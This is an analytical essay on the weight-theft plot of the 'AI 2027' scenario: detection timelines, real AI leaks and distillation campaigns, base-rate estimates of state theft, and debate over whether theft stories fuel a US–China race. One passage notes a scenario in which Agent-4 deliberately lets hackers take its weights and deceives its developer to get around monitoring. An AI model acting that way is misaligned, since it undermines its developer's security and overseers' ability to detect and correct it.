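In the other case, hackers began reading American officials' email in May 2023. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a small secret file that let them forge logins. State Department staff noticed unusual activity in mid-June and told Microsoft. On July 11, Microsoft publicly blamed a group based in China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

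| Case | From break-in to discovery | From discovery to naming a culprit |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | at least 15 months | about 3 weeks tentatively, 4 months formally |
| Microsoft email | about a month | less than a month |
| AI 2027 | hours | less than a month |

Naming a culprit within a month therefore looks plausible, especially since a president can act on secret intelligence before making it public. Discovering the theft on the same day seems optimistic. If investigators took 15 months to discover the theft of Agent-2, they would find out in May 2028, long after the October vote.

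But the hackers in both real cases wanted to stay hidden so that they could keep collecting information. The thieves in AI 2027 want one very large file and have less need to stay hidden, which should make them easier to catch. However, the public knows only about intrusions that somebody discovered, and counting the others would raise the average time to discovery. The signing key may be the closest parallel to a set of weights. Microsoft learned that hackers had it because they used it on the company's own systems, whereas the owner of stolen weights would get no such clue if the thief ran them in an isolated datacenter.

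### If nobody notices

If China copied Agent-2 in February 2027 and Agent-1 did not detect the theft, the White House would have no reason to attack DeepCent or move forces toward Taiwan, and the risk of war would stay lower through the spring. OpenBrain would keep its fast connections open, and no military or intelligence staff would join its security team. China's hackers, who had expected only one chance, could come back in March for Agent-3.

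Washington would also be badly wrong about the race. Without the theft, DeepCent would be nearly nine months behind by October, on the estimate above, and American officials might well believe that it was. The true figure would be about two months, or less if China had stolen Agent-3 as well. The committee that votes on Agent-4 would then hear a much weaker argument against stopping, and might agree to a six-month pause that it considered safe. If DeepCent worked at half of OpenBrain's earlier speed during those six months, it would make up the two months and pull ahead:

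6 × 0.5 − 2 = 1 month ahead

An undetected theft could thus lead to the pause the safety researchers want and make China the leader. Whether that would be better than the "race" ending depends on how careful DeepCent was with its models.

China might struggle to keep the secret for that long. American intelligence could notice that DeepCent was improving too fast, as happens in the AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing AIs. But analysts could attribute the improvement to something else, such as distillation, stolen algorithmic secrets or good research. They would also have little to examine if DeepCent released none of its new models.

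### If the government finds out months later

In AI 2027, the government cuts off the last spy in August, when it starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. Suppose the wiretaps also gave it its first evidence of the February theft. Officials who believed the United States was eight months ahead would discover that the lead was two months. In the scenario as written, they have had half a year by then to get used to a close race. A sudden discovery might make them more willing to consider strikes on Chinese datacenters, and would come only two months before the committee has to decide about Agent-4.

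Later retaliation would also be less effective. In AI 2027, the isolated Tianwan site's share of China's AI computing power grows from 40 percent in February to about 70 percent by December. DeepCent would already have run Agent-2 successfully for months and trained it further, so sabotage would no longer delay its first use.

OpenBrain's security would suffer most. If the government started a twelve-month program in August 2027, OpenBrain would reach SL5 in August 2028 instead of December 2027. The delay might be shorter, since Dean expected officials to step in partly because of the models' growing abilities, and they might have begun some of the work without a theft. Meanwhile, investigators would have to use months-old traffic records, which the thieves might have altered, to find out whether China had also taken Agent-3.

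### If Washington blames the wrong country

If the White House blamed Russia for a Chinese theft, it might sabotage Russian targets. That would not slow the race, because Russia has no major AI project, and DeepCent would be free to use Agent-2. OpenBrain would still improve its security, since that makes sense whoever the thief was, making a second theft harder. But in October officials would be as mistaken about China's position as if nobody had noticed the theft.

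The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. Suppose Russia had succeeded and sent the weights through servers in China. The President would then order cyberattacks on DeepCent, which was still six months behind and had stolen no weights. Chinese leaders would know the accusation was false, and might conclude that the United States was using it as an excuse for a larger attack. They could deny the theft, but so would a guilty government. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI, and it could be just as useful here.

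This mistake would also distort the October vote. Opponents of a pause could argue in good faith that DeepCent had Agent-2 and was close behind, when it was nearly nine months behind. The committee might vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 for the same reason as in the race ending, even though China had never stolen Agent-2.

Officials might also correctly blame Chinese hackers but miss that the model helped them. In the later AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 deliberately lets the hackers take its weights. An investigation that stopped at the hackers would leave Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's security. The California and New York laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. They would therefore probably require OpenBrain to report this theft even if it injured nobody, but OpenBrain could not report the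 deception unless it knew about it.

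## Real leaks, thefts and forecasts as evidence of how likely state theft is

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Companies have lost smaller or older models, employees have taken trade secrets, and Chinese companies have copied some abilities of American models by sending them millions of queries. A simple calculation from this record gives about a one in four chance of a known state theft by the end of 2029. Most security professionals polled in 2024 thought such a theft more likely than not, and much of the difference may come from thefts that would stay secret.

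### Leaks and thefts since 2022

| Date | What was taken | By whom | How it came to light | State involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google's AI trade secrets | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Google's investigation, then an indictment in March 2024 | a jury found that he meant to benefit China |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image models and code | unidentified hackers | the files appeared online | none known |
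| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal messages | a hacker | a newspaper report in July 2024 | OpenAI thought not |
| March 2023 | weights of Meta's LLaMA | an unidentified leaker | the files appeared online | none known |
| January 2024 | weights of a Mistral model, "Miqu" | a customer's employee | the file appeared online | none known |
| 2025 | xAI's source code | two former employees, allegedly | xAI's legal claims | none known |
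| April 2026 | use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but no weights | contractors | Anthropic found out | none known |
| July 2026 | access to Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's own models | Hugging Face announced it | no |
| October 2026 | conversations at OpenAI (attempted) | an engineer, allegedly | a recording device in a meeting room | under investigation |

All three weight leaks involved models much less valuable than Agent-2. Hackers stole the models of NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and pictures, by breaking into its code repositories. Meta gave LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights as a public download. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would fit on a home computer's hard drive. Agent-2's file is more than 20 times larger.

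A model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face under an anonymous account, and users soon noticed that it closely resembled a commercial model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had given customers the model file, whereas most customers of today's leading companies can only query a model on someone else's servers. A thief now usually has to break into those servers or recruit someone with access.

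The Ding case comes closest to state theft, although he took trade secrets rather than model weights. According to the indictment, which the US Justice Department announced in March 2024, Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. He started copying files in May 2022, and Google did not catch him until December 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To commit economic espionage, a person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The government doesn't have to have ordered the theft, so the verdict doesn't show that Ding was working for Chinese intelligence.

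The xAI case shows how hard it can be to prove what happened to stolen secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes xAI's allegations that one employee uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another copied code to his own device before joining OpenAI. The law firm points out that even if both allegations are true, it may take deep access to a rival's systems to tell whether the code contributed to a particular ability of the rival's model. Stolen weights are easier to recognize if the thief releases the model, as the Mistral leak showed.

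In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, but not into the systems where the company built its models. According to the *New York Times*, executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public did not learn of the breach for more than a year, so outsiders had no chance to check whether the executives were right.

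In the most recent case, in October 2026, the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials described it as an attempt to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors said he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The complaint does not allege spying, and prosecutors have not decided on a motive. They wrote in a filing, quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

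A judge first held the engineer without bail as a flight risk. In late November, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported that he had been released and that his lawyer looked forward to defending the case. If the allegations are true, stealing secrets took very little equipment. Dean suggested in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important research ideas from a leading company. Putting a microphone in a meeting room is about as simple, but a spy couldn't use one to steal several terabytes of weights.

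AI companies also report attempts to infiltrate them. In a filing with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, Constantin reports. In AI 2027, China gets Agent-2 through coerced insiders. The filing supports the idea that somebody is trying to place or recruit insiders, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of before selling shares.

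At least one website claims that weights have already reached China. AESOP Academy (2026) wrote in April that US officials had cited leaks by insiders and weights that were copied onto private Chinese servers after being briefly exposed to the public. It conceded that the government had not named the affected companies, and no official confirmation has followed. Copying weights that a company had accidentally made public would also be quite different from the operation in AI 2027.

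By contrast, Google reported in February 2026 that attempts to copy its models' abilities through ordinary access had increased, but that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*). Google can only report what it has noticed, however. The public learned of all three weight leaks because somebody put the files online, which a state would have no reason to do. Leaks by pranksters and careless customers are therefore much more likely to become public than thefts by spies.

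### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic described about 28.8 million queries from nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which it regarded as an attempt to distill its models. That is roughly 1,150 queries per account, no more than a busy programmer might send in a few months, so a company that looked at each account separately could easily miss the pattern.

In a memorandum of April 23, the White House had already accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank that studies national security. A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

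In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The companies' targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the aim as capturing a model's outputs, understanding how it reasons and using both to train another model.

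Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. So far this looks more like a trade dispute than the crisis in AI 2027, where the White House responds to a theft with cyberattacks. Martindale also notes that a company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model without ever using the American service itself, which is harder to stop than the use of fraudulent accounts.

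Calling these distillation campaigns "model theft" is misleading. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation as legitimate when researchers use it for purposes other than building a commercial competitor. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and developers now often use it to produce training data for language models. The campaigns are objectionable because they use false accounts, break terms of service and produce models that compete with the original.

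The copier also gets much less than a thief would. Suppose that each of the 28.8 million replies was 1,000 tokens long and took up 4 kilobytes:

28.8 million × 4 KB ≈ 115 GB

This is about 4 percent of the size of Agent-2's file, and it is text, so the copier still has to train a model on it. The new model will be good at what the queries covered and may be much weaker elsewhere. Someone with the weights has the whole model at once, and can also remove its safeguards directly and study how it works inside.

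Distillation may still make theft less necessary. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, those replies would have cost about $430,000, while RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a single standard operation by a leading state agency. Distillation also endangers no spies, so Beijing has less reason to risk its most valuable agents to steal a model that anyone can query.

That argument doesn't apply to models that companies keep to themselves, and it could reverse if American efforts to stop distillation succeed. A Chinese company that could no longer copy Claude's abilities through false accounts would fall further behind, so it would gain more from stealing the weights. Counting the 2026 campaigns simply as failed or successful thefts would therefore be wrong.

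The campaigns do show that Chinese companies want what is in these models and will go to some trouble to get it.

### What the security workshop thought

At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Dean called this a strong consensus and took it as a sign that the companies were far from able to keep states out.

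The result doesn't mean that the group put the chance at 78 percent. Someone who thinks a theft 55 percent likely and someone who thinks it certain would both agree with the statement. If the 21 who agreed each gave a chance between 50 and 100 percent, and the other six gave one between zero and 50, the group's average could lie almost anywhere:

lowest: (21 × 50 + 6 × 0) ÷ 27 ≈ 39 percent

highest: (21 × 100 + 6 × 50) ÷ 27 ≈ 89 percent

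People who attend workshops on AI security are also more likely than other specialists to think that AI companies have a security problem. But they know better than most people how the companies protect their models and how states break in.

The statement covered thefts that stay secret, which makes it hard to check. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, where people put odds on future events, need public evidence to settle a question. Suppose that the chance of a state theft before 2030 is 60 percent, and that the public would hear about it in time in 40 percent of cases. A well-informed forecaster should then give only this chance that the question will end in a "yes":

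0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent

The two groups could hold the same beliefs about Chinese hackers, even though the 24 percent and the workshop's view may seem to conflict.

Small changes in a forecasting question's wording also matter. If the question was whether any AI company would lose control of a model's weights, the leaks from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral would each have made the answer yes. None of them would count if the question required a leading company's best model. The answer to a question about "AI secrets" and a foreign government might depend on whether Ding's conviction was enough. The rules also have to cover a theft that happens in 2029 but comes to light in 2031.

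### A base rate from seven quiet years

Another approach is to ignore the details of security and start from how often states have stolen model weights. No state is known to have done so in the seven years from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to 2026. The chance is still above zero, and Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate it. If an event has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the rule puts its chance next year at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

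theft in 2027: (0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 1/9 ≈ 11 percent

If 2027 is quiet too, the chance for 2028 falls to one in ten, and after another quiet year the chance for 2029 is one in eleven. The chance of at least one theft in the three years is therefore:

1 − (8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11) = 3/11 ≈ 27 percent

The rule assumes that the yearly chance is fixed and that, before looking at the record, every value from zero to 100 percent is equally plausible. This assumption is pessimistic because it implies a 50 percent chance of a theft in the first year. Jeffreys' prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to very low and very high yearly chances. With the same seven quiet years, it gives 16 percent.

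The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one case in 2027–2029 |
|---|---|
| No state theft of leading weights since 2020 | 27% |
| The same, with Jeffreys' prior | 16% |
| Counting only from 2023, when GPT-4 came out | 38% |
| Counting only 2026 | 60% |
| State-linked thefts of AI secrets, with Ding as the one case | 49% |
| Leaks of any well-known model's weights, in three of seven years | 79% |
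| The public hears of half of all state thefts | 45%, including secret ones |
| The public hears of a quarter of them | 60%, including secret ones |
| The yearly chance starts at 11% and doubles each year | 62% |

Starting the count later raises the estimate because it includes fewer years without a known theft. There is a reasonable case for starting later, since a state would have gained little by stealing GPT-3 in 2020, and the lack of a known theft then is weak evidence about the risk to more valuable models. But with only one year of evidence, the 60 percent estimate mostly reflects the rule's pessimistic starting assumption.

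The 79 percent covers leaks of any kind, so it is easy to misuse as an estimate of state theft. Another leak like LLaMA or "Miqu" would count, but it would have little effect on a race between governments. The Ding row is closer to state theft, but his case involved algorithmic secrets, which are much easier to carry away than weights.

The assumed share of thefts that go undetected affects the result more than most of the other assumptions. If the yearly chance of a theft were 20 percent and every theft became public, the chance of seven years in a row without a known theft would be 21 percent (0.8⁷). If only half became public, the yearly chance of a known theft would be 10 percent, and the chance of seven such years would be 48 percent (0.9⁷). The lack of known thefts would then be much weaker evidence that thefts are rare. Repeating this calculation for every possible yearly chance, and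 weighting each by how well it fits the record, gives the 45 percent in the table.

Nearly all the extra thefts are ones the public never hears about. The chance of a publicly known theft by the end of 2029 stays at about 27 percent if half of thefts become public, and falls to 23 percent if a quarter do. Assuming that half become public may be too optimistic. Specialists in another of Dean's polls gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would discover a theft within a month, and a government that knows about one may not announce it. The most recent years are the least certain because thefts can take a long time to discover, as when Google took 19 months to catch Ding.

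The last row allows for a growing motive, and there is some evidence of one. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China, but he clearly knows what these models can do and would presumably like to have them.

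American companies have since found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Faisal notes that an adversary who obtained these findings might be able to read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A spy agency might want the research notes more than the model, but both are now much more valuable than anything an AI company had in 2020.

Doubling the chance of theft every year is only an illustration. Better security could slow or reverse the growth, and cheap distillation could weaken the motive to steal weights.

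### Why the workshop was more worried

The workshop's participants were thinking about five years, from late 2024 to the end of 2029, while the base rate covers three. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance over the five years, spread evenly, would now have this much left for the last three:

1 − 0.3^(3/5) ≈ 51 percent

That is well above 27 percent, but close to the 45 percent that follows if the public hears of only half of all thefts. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from comparing all thefts with publicly known ones.

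The rest probably comes from what the participants knew about security. The rule of succession would give the same estimate for a company with no security as for one at SL5. The specialists knew that the leading companies' security was not built to stop a state, and it still isn't. According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in August that neither it nor any other leading developer was secure enough against such attackers. Anthropic does, however, dispute the latest outside assessment of its security because, it says, RAND had no access to its internal systems.

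Weak security is hard to square with a completely clean record. Suppose that a state has made one serious attempt a year since 2020, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one has already worked would be:

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92 percent

If those figures are right, a state has probably already stolen a leading model and kept quiet about it. Otherwise, either serious attempts began only recently, because earlier models were not worth the trouble, or the companies are harder to rob than the specialists think. If states have only just started trying, the absence of known state thefts before 2026 is little comfort. Only the last explanation gives much reason for optimism, and no public evidence settles which is right.

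There seems to be about a 50% chance that a state will copy some leading company's weights between now and the end of 2029, and perhaps a 25% chance that the public will learn of such a theft by then. These are rough judgments, and someone who trusts the companies' new upload limits could defend putting the chance of theft at 25%.

AI 2027 needs something much more specific. If the even odds were spread evenly over the three years, the chance of a theft in January or February 2027 would be:

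1 − 0.5^(2/36) ≈ 4 percent

The figure is lower still because the thief would also have to be China and the model would have to be the best in the world. But the exact month matters little to the plot, since a theft in late 2027 or 2028 could still give China a model like Agent-2 at about the same point in the race.

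## The charge that theft stories entrench a US–China race

Critics of AI 2027 and similar stories make three separate claims. The first is that the stories wrongly describe China as a country that trails the United States, steals to keep up and is set on building superintelligence. The second is that readers take the stories as advice to race, whatever the writers intended. The third is that telling such stories makes a race more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a critic could be right about how American officials read AI 2027 and wrong about what China is doing.

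### Is China like this?

In AI 2027, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026. The real government seems to have done nothing like this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) reports that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralize computing power. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan from March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but only cautiously. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said on the *Interesting Times* podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that he finds it hard to call the competition a race because the two countries want such different things from AI.

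In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has 35 years of experience building technology businesses in China, describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors that coordinate very little. He says that even Beijing had little idea what DeepSeek was doing before the company became famous in January 2025. He also rejects the idea that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation, because researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. That figure shows that China can do a great deal without stealing, though it may also be good at espionage. Graylin concedes that the state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, so the merger in AI 2027 could still happen.

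One reader of the scenario thought its General Secretary lacked a motive to nationalize AI research. He does so partly because China is falling behind on algorithms, but the difference is small enough that a government might not notice it. The same reader asked why Chinese companies would stop publishing their weights. Free models reduce the profits of American rivals, win goodwill abroad, and may help China more than other countries because it has so much industry that could use them. A defender of the scenario agreed that China might keep publishing while it was behind. It has done so thus far, and Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

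The scenario is fairly accurate in describing China as behind the US and short of chips. Its account of Chinese theft has some indirect support from Linwei Ding's conviction and the distillation campaigns. The evidence is weakest for its portrayal of the Chinese government as determined to build superintelligence.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions a more basic assumption about how quickly AI could change the balance of power. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he criticizes Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic assumed that a military could field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics.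 He also thinks China is worse than the United States at spreading new technology. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

If Ding is right, a theft that closes a gap of several months matters much less, because neither country could put the model to wide use in that time. But one of his readers objected that he hardly considers AI that improves itself. DeepCent only needs Agent-2 to do research inside one company, not to spread through the Chinese economy. Ding partly answers this with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product entirely from AI-written code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. The experiment suggests that even an AI company needs time to reorganize around a new model, but probably months rather than decades.

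### What JD Vance took from AI 2027

The AI 2027 team writes that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". In the race ending, the AIs kill almost everyone in China as well as the United States. In the slowdown ending, the team endorses the choice to slow down but not much else.

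The blogger SE Gyges thinks these disclaimers matter little, because readers take the story as a recommendation and as a warning about competition with China. The race drives most of the plot, and he argues that rewriting the story for entertainment made the thriller overshadow the material on safety. He also points out that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while the American one might turn out safe, so making AI safe and making America win look like the same goal.

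That last objection seems to me the hardest to answer.

A defender of the scenario replied that the outcome depends on which country is careful, so if China had slowed down and the United States had not, the American AI would be the dangerous one. This follows from the scenario's logic, but readers have to infer it because neither ending shows it. Scott Alexander's short summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* goes straight from China stealing the weights to an arms race.

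SE Gyges's main evidence is an interview that Vice President JD Vance gave to Ross Douthat, host of the podcast Interesting Times. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) listed it on May 21, seven weeks after the scenario came out. Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't know, and he said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

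SE Gyges considers this a complete failure for a story meant to make a pause thinkable. Another reader of the exchange called it a big accomplishment. That reader reasoned that American policymakers had for more than a decade wanted to beat China at every new technology, so a vice president who didn't dismiss a pause had apparently understood some of the danger.

Vance's other statements don't settle whether AI 2027 affected his answer to Douthat. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His "I don't know" to Douthat is a little more open than that, though he was answering a different question. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that in another interview he told the radio host Glenn Beck that the United States was ahead of China and that keeping its dominance was critical for military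 defense. He talked about beating China both before and after he read the scenario.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about Plan A, write that millions of people have read AI 2027, but there seems to be no published measure of what those readers concluded. An experiment could test the story's effect by giving some people the original and others a version in which the company two months behind OpenBrain is an American rival instead of DeepCent, then asking both groups whether they support a pause. With about 400 readers for each version, the experiment would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference in support.

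### How Chinese media told the story

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* provides the best evidence about readers in China. It analyzes nine items from news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, found in a search that mainly covered April 4 to 7, 2025.

| Item | Views counted | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| Article on Sina Finance and The Paper | unknown | a timeline with every Chinese element removed |
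| Discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 | users argue about the race and about anti-China bias |
| Video walkthrough on Bilibili | 105 | most of the early Chinese scenes, but not the later protests in China |
| Podcast excerpt on Bilibili | 844 | ends before the part about a race with China |
| Weibo post | not given | a brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's blog | not given | the theft, the merged Chinese project and the lag |
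| Juejin post | 24 | the theft and Taiwan, under the label of science fiction |
| Tencent News post | not given | a joke about China "waking up", but no race |
| Yumiok post | not given | none |

Four of the nine articles left out the race, and only a few described the theft. The researchers suspect that writers censored themselves to protect their accounts, since people in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software. They also considered that editors or officials might have told writers what to leave out, particularly for the article on the two mainstream sites, but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

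The Zhihu discussion had more than 99 percent of the countable views, though the mainstream article may have reached many more people. Many Zhihu commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. Some suspected the predictions were meant to influence American policy, and a few wanted their own government to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. Someone who commented on the study thought the phrase "stealing weights" would put Chinese readers off before they reached the main argument, especially now that they had good reason to be proud of their technology industry.

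The story annoyed some Chinese readers and may have hardened the views of a few. But the study covers a small sample from a few days, and the people who wrote angry comments may already have held those views. It also can't show how Chinese officials reacted. Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, commented on a draft of the study, so it is not entirely independent of them.

### Can a story start a race?

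Talk of an AI race is older than AI 2027. Transformer traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American companies could make them fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead.

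In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's later advice on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, but this history makes it hard to blame Washington's attitude on AI 2027, which was published in April 2025 and at most gave officials a more vivid version of something they already believed.

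In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that belief in a race could create one. When one government invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each round of spending then looks like proof that the race was real. Transformer gives a small example from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. The participant was complaining about official policy, though, and a story by a nonprofit presumably carries less weight.

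A game that Graylin discusses helps to show when a story could matter. In a stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag that feeds each of them for a month. A hunter who goes after hares alone gets a week's food, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin uses the game to argue for cooperation on superintelligence, but the same payoffs could describe a joint pause. If *p* is the chance that the other side will cooperate, and a month is four weeks, cooperating is worth it when:

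4 × *p* > 1, so *p* > 25 percent

A leader who thought the rival had a 30 percent chance of pausing too would pause, but would race if a story lowered that estimate to 20 percent. The story would not affect the leader's choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. Vance raised the question of this probability with Douthat when he asked whether China would pause too. A theft story probably lowers most readers' estimate of it, even though China repeatedly asks for a treaty in AI 2027.

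Arbel and Tokson also deny that anyone could win such a race, because AI development has no end point and knowledge spreads. OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how o1 worked, but its release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The only lasting victory, they argue, would be to conquer or permanently disable the other country. They accept one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so fast that its owner's lead keeps growing, but doubt that the gains would compound for long. AI 2027 assumes that exception, so it differs from Arbel and Tokson mostly on the pace of automated research.

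These critics expect espionage in any real race and think the companies' security is often too weak to stop a capable state. They see this as a reason to slow down, because the faster America develops a model, the sooner China has one like it. In AI 2027, for example, China steals Agent-2.

Defenders of the theft story can therefore reply that leaving out espionage would mislead readers, including those who want a pause. A government that ignored espionage would plan for a lead it might not have. The greater danger is repeating the same version of the story, as RAND's planners did with surprise attacks.

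### The talks of 2026

In AI 2027, China's approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere" in August 2027. The real governments were talking almost a year earlier. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that they had just held their first dialogue on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At the White House that day, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

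The summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for discussing serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. An escaped model would be an obvious case, but a theft would be more awkward because American officials would be calling the government they suspected.

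Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

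These talks are evidence against the claim that theft stories have locked the two countries into a race. They took place under an administration whose vice president had read AI 2027, the best-known of those stories. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. AI 2027 is partly about such fears and may have helped spread them, but so did many other things, and nobody has traced AI's place on the agenda to any single source.

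The talks don't show that the scenario is wrong either. China's leaders want an arms control treaty in the scenario too. Nothing announced in 2026 limits how fast either country develops AI or lets inspectors into a datacenter. The scenario also seems roughly right that Beijing would ask for restraint and Washington would be reluctant. In the "Optimal China" game, too, a worried Chinese government could not get a deal.

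The biggest difference is that the real talks didn't follow a known theft. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in the same month as the White House summit, which still went ahead. A stolen flagship model and a round of retaliatory cyberattacks would be much harder to set aside.

### Other thieves

Writers who worry about the race framing could make the United States the thief. Suppose that DeepCent is ahead and American spies copy its model. In AI 2027, China's theft narrows the gap for a while, but an American theft would put the United States in front because OpenBrain has twice as many chips. If OpenBrain worked twice as fast with the same model, it would make as much progress in six months as DeepCent could in a year. Chinese safety researchers who wanted a pause would hear that the Americans were about to overtake them. American readers might find this version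 instructive, though it requires a secret Chinese model better than any in the United States. At present, American companies can build on Chinese models without stealing them. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, whose coding model turned out to be adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Theft by a third country would affect the US–China race less. If Russia had stolen Agent-2, it would have gained an AI that was excellent at hacking, but DeepCent would have stayed well behind, and the case against a pause in October would have been weaker. A country with large datacenters and no leading AI company of its own would gain more than Russia.

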